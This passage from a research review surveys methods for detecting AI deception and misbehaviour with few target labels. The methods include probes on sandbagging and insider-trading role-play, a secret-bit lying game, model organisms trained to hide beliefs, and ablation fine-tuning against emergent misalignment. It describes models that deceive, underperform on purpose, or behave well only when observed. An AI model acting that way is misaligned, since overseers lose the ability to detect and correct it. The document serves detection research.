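With three examples of each class, this is $0.67s^2$. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, it is $0.33s^2$, the same as with six of each. In this model, adding unlimited negatives helps about as much as doubling a balanced training set. The gain is large with three positives but very small with 100, when the estimate is already good.

Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a language model to write new spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the positives with these synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the real ones would have. Going up to ten or 20 times as many made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the synthetic text.

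The gains from extra negatives did not clearly carry over to a new distribution. When the probes trained on emails classified text messages, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150. They lowered recall, measured as the share of spam caught at a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate messages, by 0.031 in the first range and 0.059 in the second.

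Recall at a low false-alarm rate matters more than AUROC when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches half of these while flagging 1% of the honest ones. In a million conversations, it will catch 50 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 200 for each deceptive conversation it catches.

The main experiments used no validation set, because someone with only three positive examples can't spare any for validation. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings in advance, so the number of positives they report includes all the positives they used. In a supplementary test, they tuned the settings on labelled examples that they left out of the count. The label counts in the main experiments are therefore realistic, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder.

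### Deception probes on new datasets

A deception probe trained without labels from the target dataset can perform much worse than is possible with the same activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B played deceptive roles. One target dataset contained a simulated trader's reports to its manager after possible insider trading, and another contained *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance.

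Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions in which the source activations varied most. A language model then read the source examples at the two extremes of each direction and rated how likely the difference between them was to apply elsewhere. They trained a new probe on the 19 directions with the highest rating, still using only source labels.

| AUROC | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
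| Source labels, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source labels, 19 selected directions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source labels, directions selected with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target labels | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The selected directions closed 78% of the gap on the trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. Those percentages use the third row as the ceiling. Measured against the probe trained on target labels, they are 76% and 21%:

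$$\frac{0.881 - 0.706}{0.936 - 0.706} \approx 0.76, \qquad \frac{0.662 - 0.606}{0.869 - 0.606} \approx 0.21.$$

The target-trained probe's scores show that the activations contained the necessary information and that the source-trained probe had relied on the wrong directions. Networks that classify birds by their backgrounds fail in the same way. The scores don't show what a handful of labels would achieve, because the target-trained probe was trained on four fifths of each target dataset at a time.

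*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an extreme case. A language model learned a game in which it tells a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either. The probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 in conversations with rivals. When Jayabahu added labelled conversations with rivals to the probe's training data, the AUROC rose to 1.000.

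An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks almost every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. As in CIFAR-Flip, a few target labels would expose the reversal, but no number of labels from conversations with allies would. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of target labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The bit also appears in the game's prompt, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it.

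Varied source data can remove much of the need for target labels. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model knowingly stated a falsehood. The probes worked well on sabotage by AI agents, which was absent from the training data, and their performance was still improving at the largest training size. The researchers did tailor the method to one of the two sabotage benchmarks, where they prompted the model with a more specific question before applying the probe because vaguer questions caused false alarms.

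### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

When correct labels are expensive, a developer can also buy cheaper, less reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two. In their main experiments a good label costs \$1 and a weak one \$0.10, in an invented currency, so the possible purchases satisfy

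$$0.10\, n_{\text{weak}} + 1.00\, n_{\text{good}} \le \text{budget}.$$

A budget of \$256 buys 256 good labels, 2,560 weak ones, or a mixture such as 128 good and 1,280 weak.

The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the model to be trained was the larger Llama-3 8B. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language benchmarks, such as judging whether an answer to a question about everyday life is right. Mallen and Belrose call their main recipe *sequential* fine-tuning:

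1. Give the large model a new output layer and fine-tune it on the weak labels, using LoRA.
2. Stop when performance on held-out weak labels no longer improves, and keep the best version.
3. Fine-tune that version on a separate set of examples with good labels.
4. Stop in the same way, using held-out good labels.

If the budget includes only one kind of label, the stage that uses the other kind is skipped. The held-out labels count towards the budget, which many of the studies described earlier did not ensure. The recipe is nearly the same as the simple baseline that Zhu and colleagues compared with methods for noisy labels, except that the noisy labels are not free here, so a developer has to decide whether they are worth buying.

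| Budget | Accuracy (%), sequential fine-tuning | Accuracy (%), with two examples in the prompt | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60 | 63 | 100% |
| \$65 | 70 | 75 | 100% |
| \$257 | 77 | 77 | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82 | 84 | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87 | 88 | 0% |

The results fall into three regimes. At the lowest budgets, about \$65 or less, the developer should buy only weak labels, because 65 good labels are too few to train the model well and 650 mostly correct ones train it better. This is the *quantity-dominant* regime. At the highest budgets, several thousand dollars, the developer can buy enough good labels to train the model fully, and weak ones only add errors. This is the *quality-dominant* regime.

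The *mixed* regime lies between these. At \$257 the best purchase was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, which splits the money almost evenly. The model learns what the task is from the first weak labels. After many of them, one good label improves it more than another ten weak ones, so the developer should switch to good labels. The upper boundary isn't sharp. Mallen and Belrose place the start of the quality-dominant regime at about \$1,024, but in the table the best mixture at \$1,025 still includes some weak labels.

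Putting two examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to five points at the same budget, and it made little difference whether their labels were good or weak. Another variant used the good labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage. It reached 79% at \$257, against 77% for the plain recipe, but this is a weak result because the uncertainty is one to three points. This variant also requires someone to label examples halfway through training.

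These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the mixture that scored best on the test data. A developer with \$257 would have to guess the mixture. Mallen and Belrose also trained their weak labeller on 8,000 correct labels, which at \$1 each would cost more than the largest budget in the table. That cost doesn't matter if the weak labeller stands in for hurried or inexpert people, but it would matter to a developer who trained a weak labeller the same way.

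Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten good labels, though its earlier training may have made such questions easy. Weak labels should therefore become less useful as models improve, at least on tasks the models already have the knowledge to do. The experiments don't cover tasks that are hard for human experts or uses that need more than 99% accuracy.

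### Reward models tested without target labels

Some researchers rule out target labels to find out how well training on behaviour that people can judge carries over to behaviour they can't. An early example, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), tests how well reward models judge which of two responses to an instruction is better. Developers use such judgements to train other language models.

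Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts and selected 15 hard ones for the benchmark. In one, the source contains ordinary instructions, while the target instructions forbid something and mention a reward, such as \$100, for doing it anyway. A method could train only on source data and saw the target examples one at a time. The score is

$$\frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is target accuracy after training on the source, $Z$ is accuracy without any training, and $T$ is the accuracy of the best method trained on target labels. Clymer and colleagues limited this last method to 650 target examples. A source-only method that matched it on every shift would score 48%.

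Without target labels, LoRA scored 4%. The best method, which classifies responses using the difference between the average activations for good and bad ones, scored 12%, a quarter of the way to the ceiling. With target labels, LoRA did better, reaching an average accuracy of 94% compared with 86% for the activation method. Because the better method depended on whether target labels were available, neither comparison can replace the other.

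Clymer and colleagues recognise two flaws in their ceiling. Training on target examples can teach the model a new skill, when the aim was to measure what it could already do. The model can also exploit shortcuts in the target data. In their datasets on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, certain phrases in the prompt always revealed the correct answer, so the team removed these phrases before measuring the ceiling. Both flaws make the ceiling too high, which makes a source-only method look worse than it is.

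Weak labels add a further difficulty. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used a small reward model to label response pairs from one dataset, trained a larger model on those labels, and tested it on other datasets about the same broad quality, helpfulness or harmlessness. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises changes in the larger model's activations:

$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{pre}} \rVert^2.$$

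Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the loss on the weak labels, $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{pre}}$ are the final-layer activations of the trained and original models, $d$ is their length, and the penalty is averaged over the tokens of the response. The penalty is meant to prevent the kind of feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in image networks.

| Gain over the small model (points), after training on HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
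|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Smaller LoRA modules | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping on source data | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Simple precautions recovered part of the gain on both targets, and an older method, which penalizes changes to the weights, did better than ANCHOR on one of them. With a different pair of models, ANCHOR's larger model did worse than the small one on Anthropic Helpful.

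Le and colleagues also compared the methods with a large model trained on correct labels. Averaged over all their settings, ordinary training fell 6.37 points short of this ceiling on unfamiliar datasets and ANCHOR fell 5.45 points short. The weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those points for ordinary training and 0.23 for ANCHOR. The other 5.22 points remained even when the large model had correct source labels, so better ones could not have removed them. The obvious next experiment is to test whether a few dozen labels from each new dataset would.

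### Behaviour that a model shows only when unobserved

All of this assumes that someone could collect the target labels. For the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, that may be impossible. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it might be observed and pursues another aim when it isn't. The developer's records then contain no examples of the bad behaviour, and labelling more of them can't produce any. Jayabahu points out that the remedy in the secret-bit game has this problem, since a developer who hasn't yet caught a model deceiving has no labelled deceptions to add.

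A researcher can't label a transcript as strategic deception just because it looks suspicious. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The researcher therefore has to know what the model believed and was trying to do. Smith et al. argue that the field lacks examples labelled this way with confidence, and that the usual substitutes don't fully solve the problem.

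Role-play is the most common substitute. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Its reply was false, but it may not have been trying to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider trading scenario. The study of probes with few positives and the study of selected directions both used these datasets, so even their target labels may partly measure role-play rather than deception.

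Another substitute is a *model organism*, a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. It is hard to show that such a model is lying and hasn't just learned to produce a false sentence. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed it. They then tested lie detectors that don't use this reasoning. The detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Guessing gives 0.50.

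That is a large drop between two artificial kinds of lying, and the shift to a real case could be larger. Cooney and colleagues also point out that researchers must be able to detect a model organism's lie somewhere to prove that it is lying, so the test set can't include lies that nobody can detect.

Methods that use no target examples at all are a natural response. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* is one. It looks for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, using only the training data or the model's replies to generic prompts. A person, or another language model, examines the text that activates each direction most strongly and selects the unwanted ones. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, except that each activation $h$ loses its component along every selected direction $u_k$:

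$$h' = h - \sum_k (u_k^\top h)\, u_k,$$

where the $u_k$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. The model can still learn the task, but not by using those directions.

In the main test, models fine-tuned on insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablating directions associated with crime, violence and secrets reduced the harmful answers by a factor of 18 in one model and six in another, while the models still learned to write insecure code. In tasks where a misleading cue was present in all the training data, accuracy on data with the cue reversed rose in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. The method fails when nobody can find a direction for the unwanted concept, and a model may represent the concept in another way. For the harmful answers, examples of good behaviour are easy to obtain, and the method's developers expect that adding them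 would work better.

That concession doesn't count against the method, which is meant for cases where labelled target examples are missing. When nobody can label the target, the fair comparison is with other source-only methods.

Training on target labels is still worth doing in the laboratory, because it shows how much source-only methods could improve. Researchers who build a stand-in for hidden deception know which examples are deceptive, so they can train a detector on those labels and compare the source-only ones with it. On sandbagging, the source-only probe reached an AUROC of 0.662 and the target-trained probe reached 0.869, which leaves a lot of room for a better source-only method. In the secret-bit game, training on target labels showed that the model's activations still contained the truth, although the source-only score of 0.006 could have suggested otherwise. The measured gap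 applies only to the stand-in, and a shortcut in the stand-in's labels will exaggerate it.

Once someone confirms a first real case of deception, the developer has one positive example and thousands of negatives, and can refit a probe in minutes. A specialised method for detecting that behaviour should then have to beat the refitted probe. But the cases people catch are likely to be the clumsier ones, so a support set made from them will differ from the deceptions that remain hidden.
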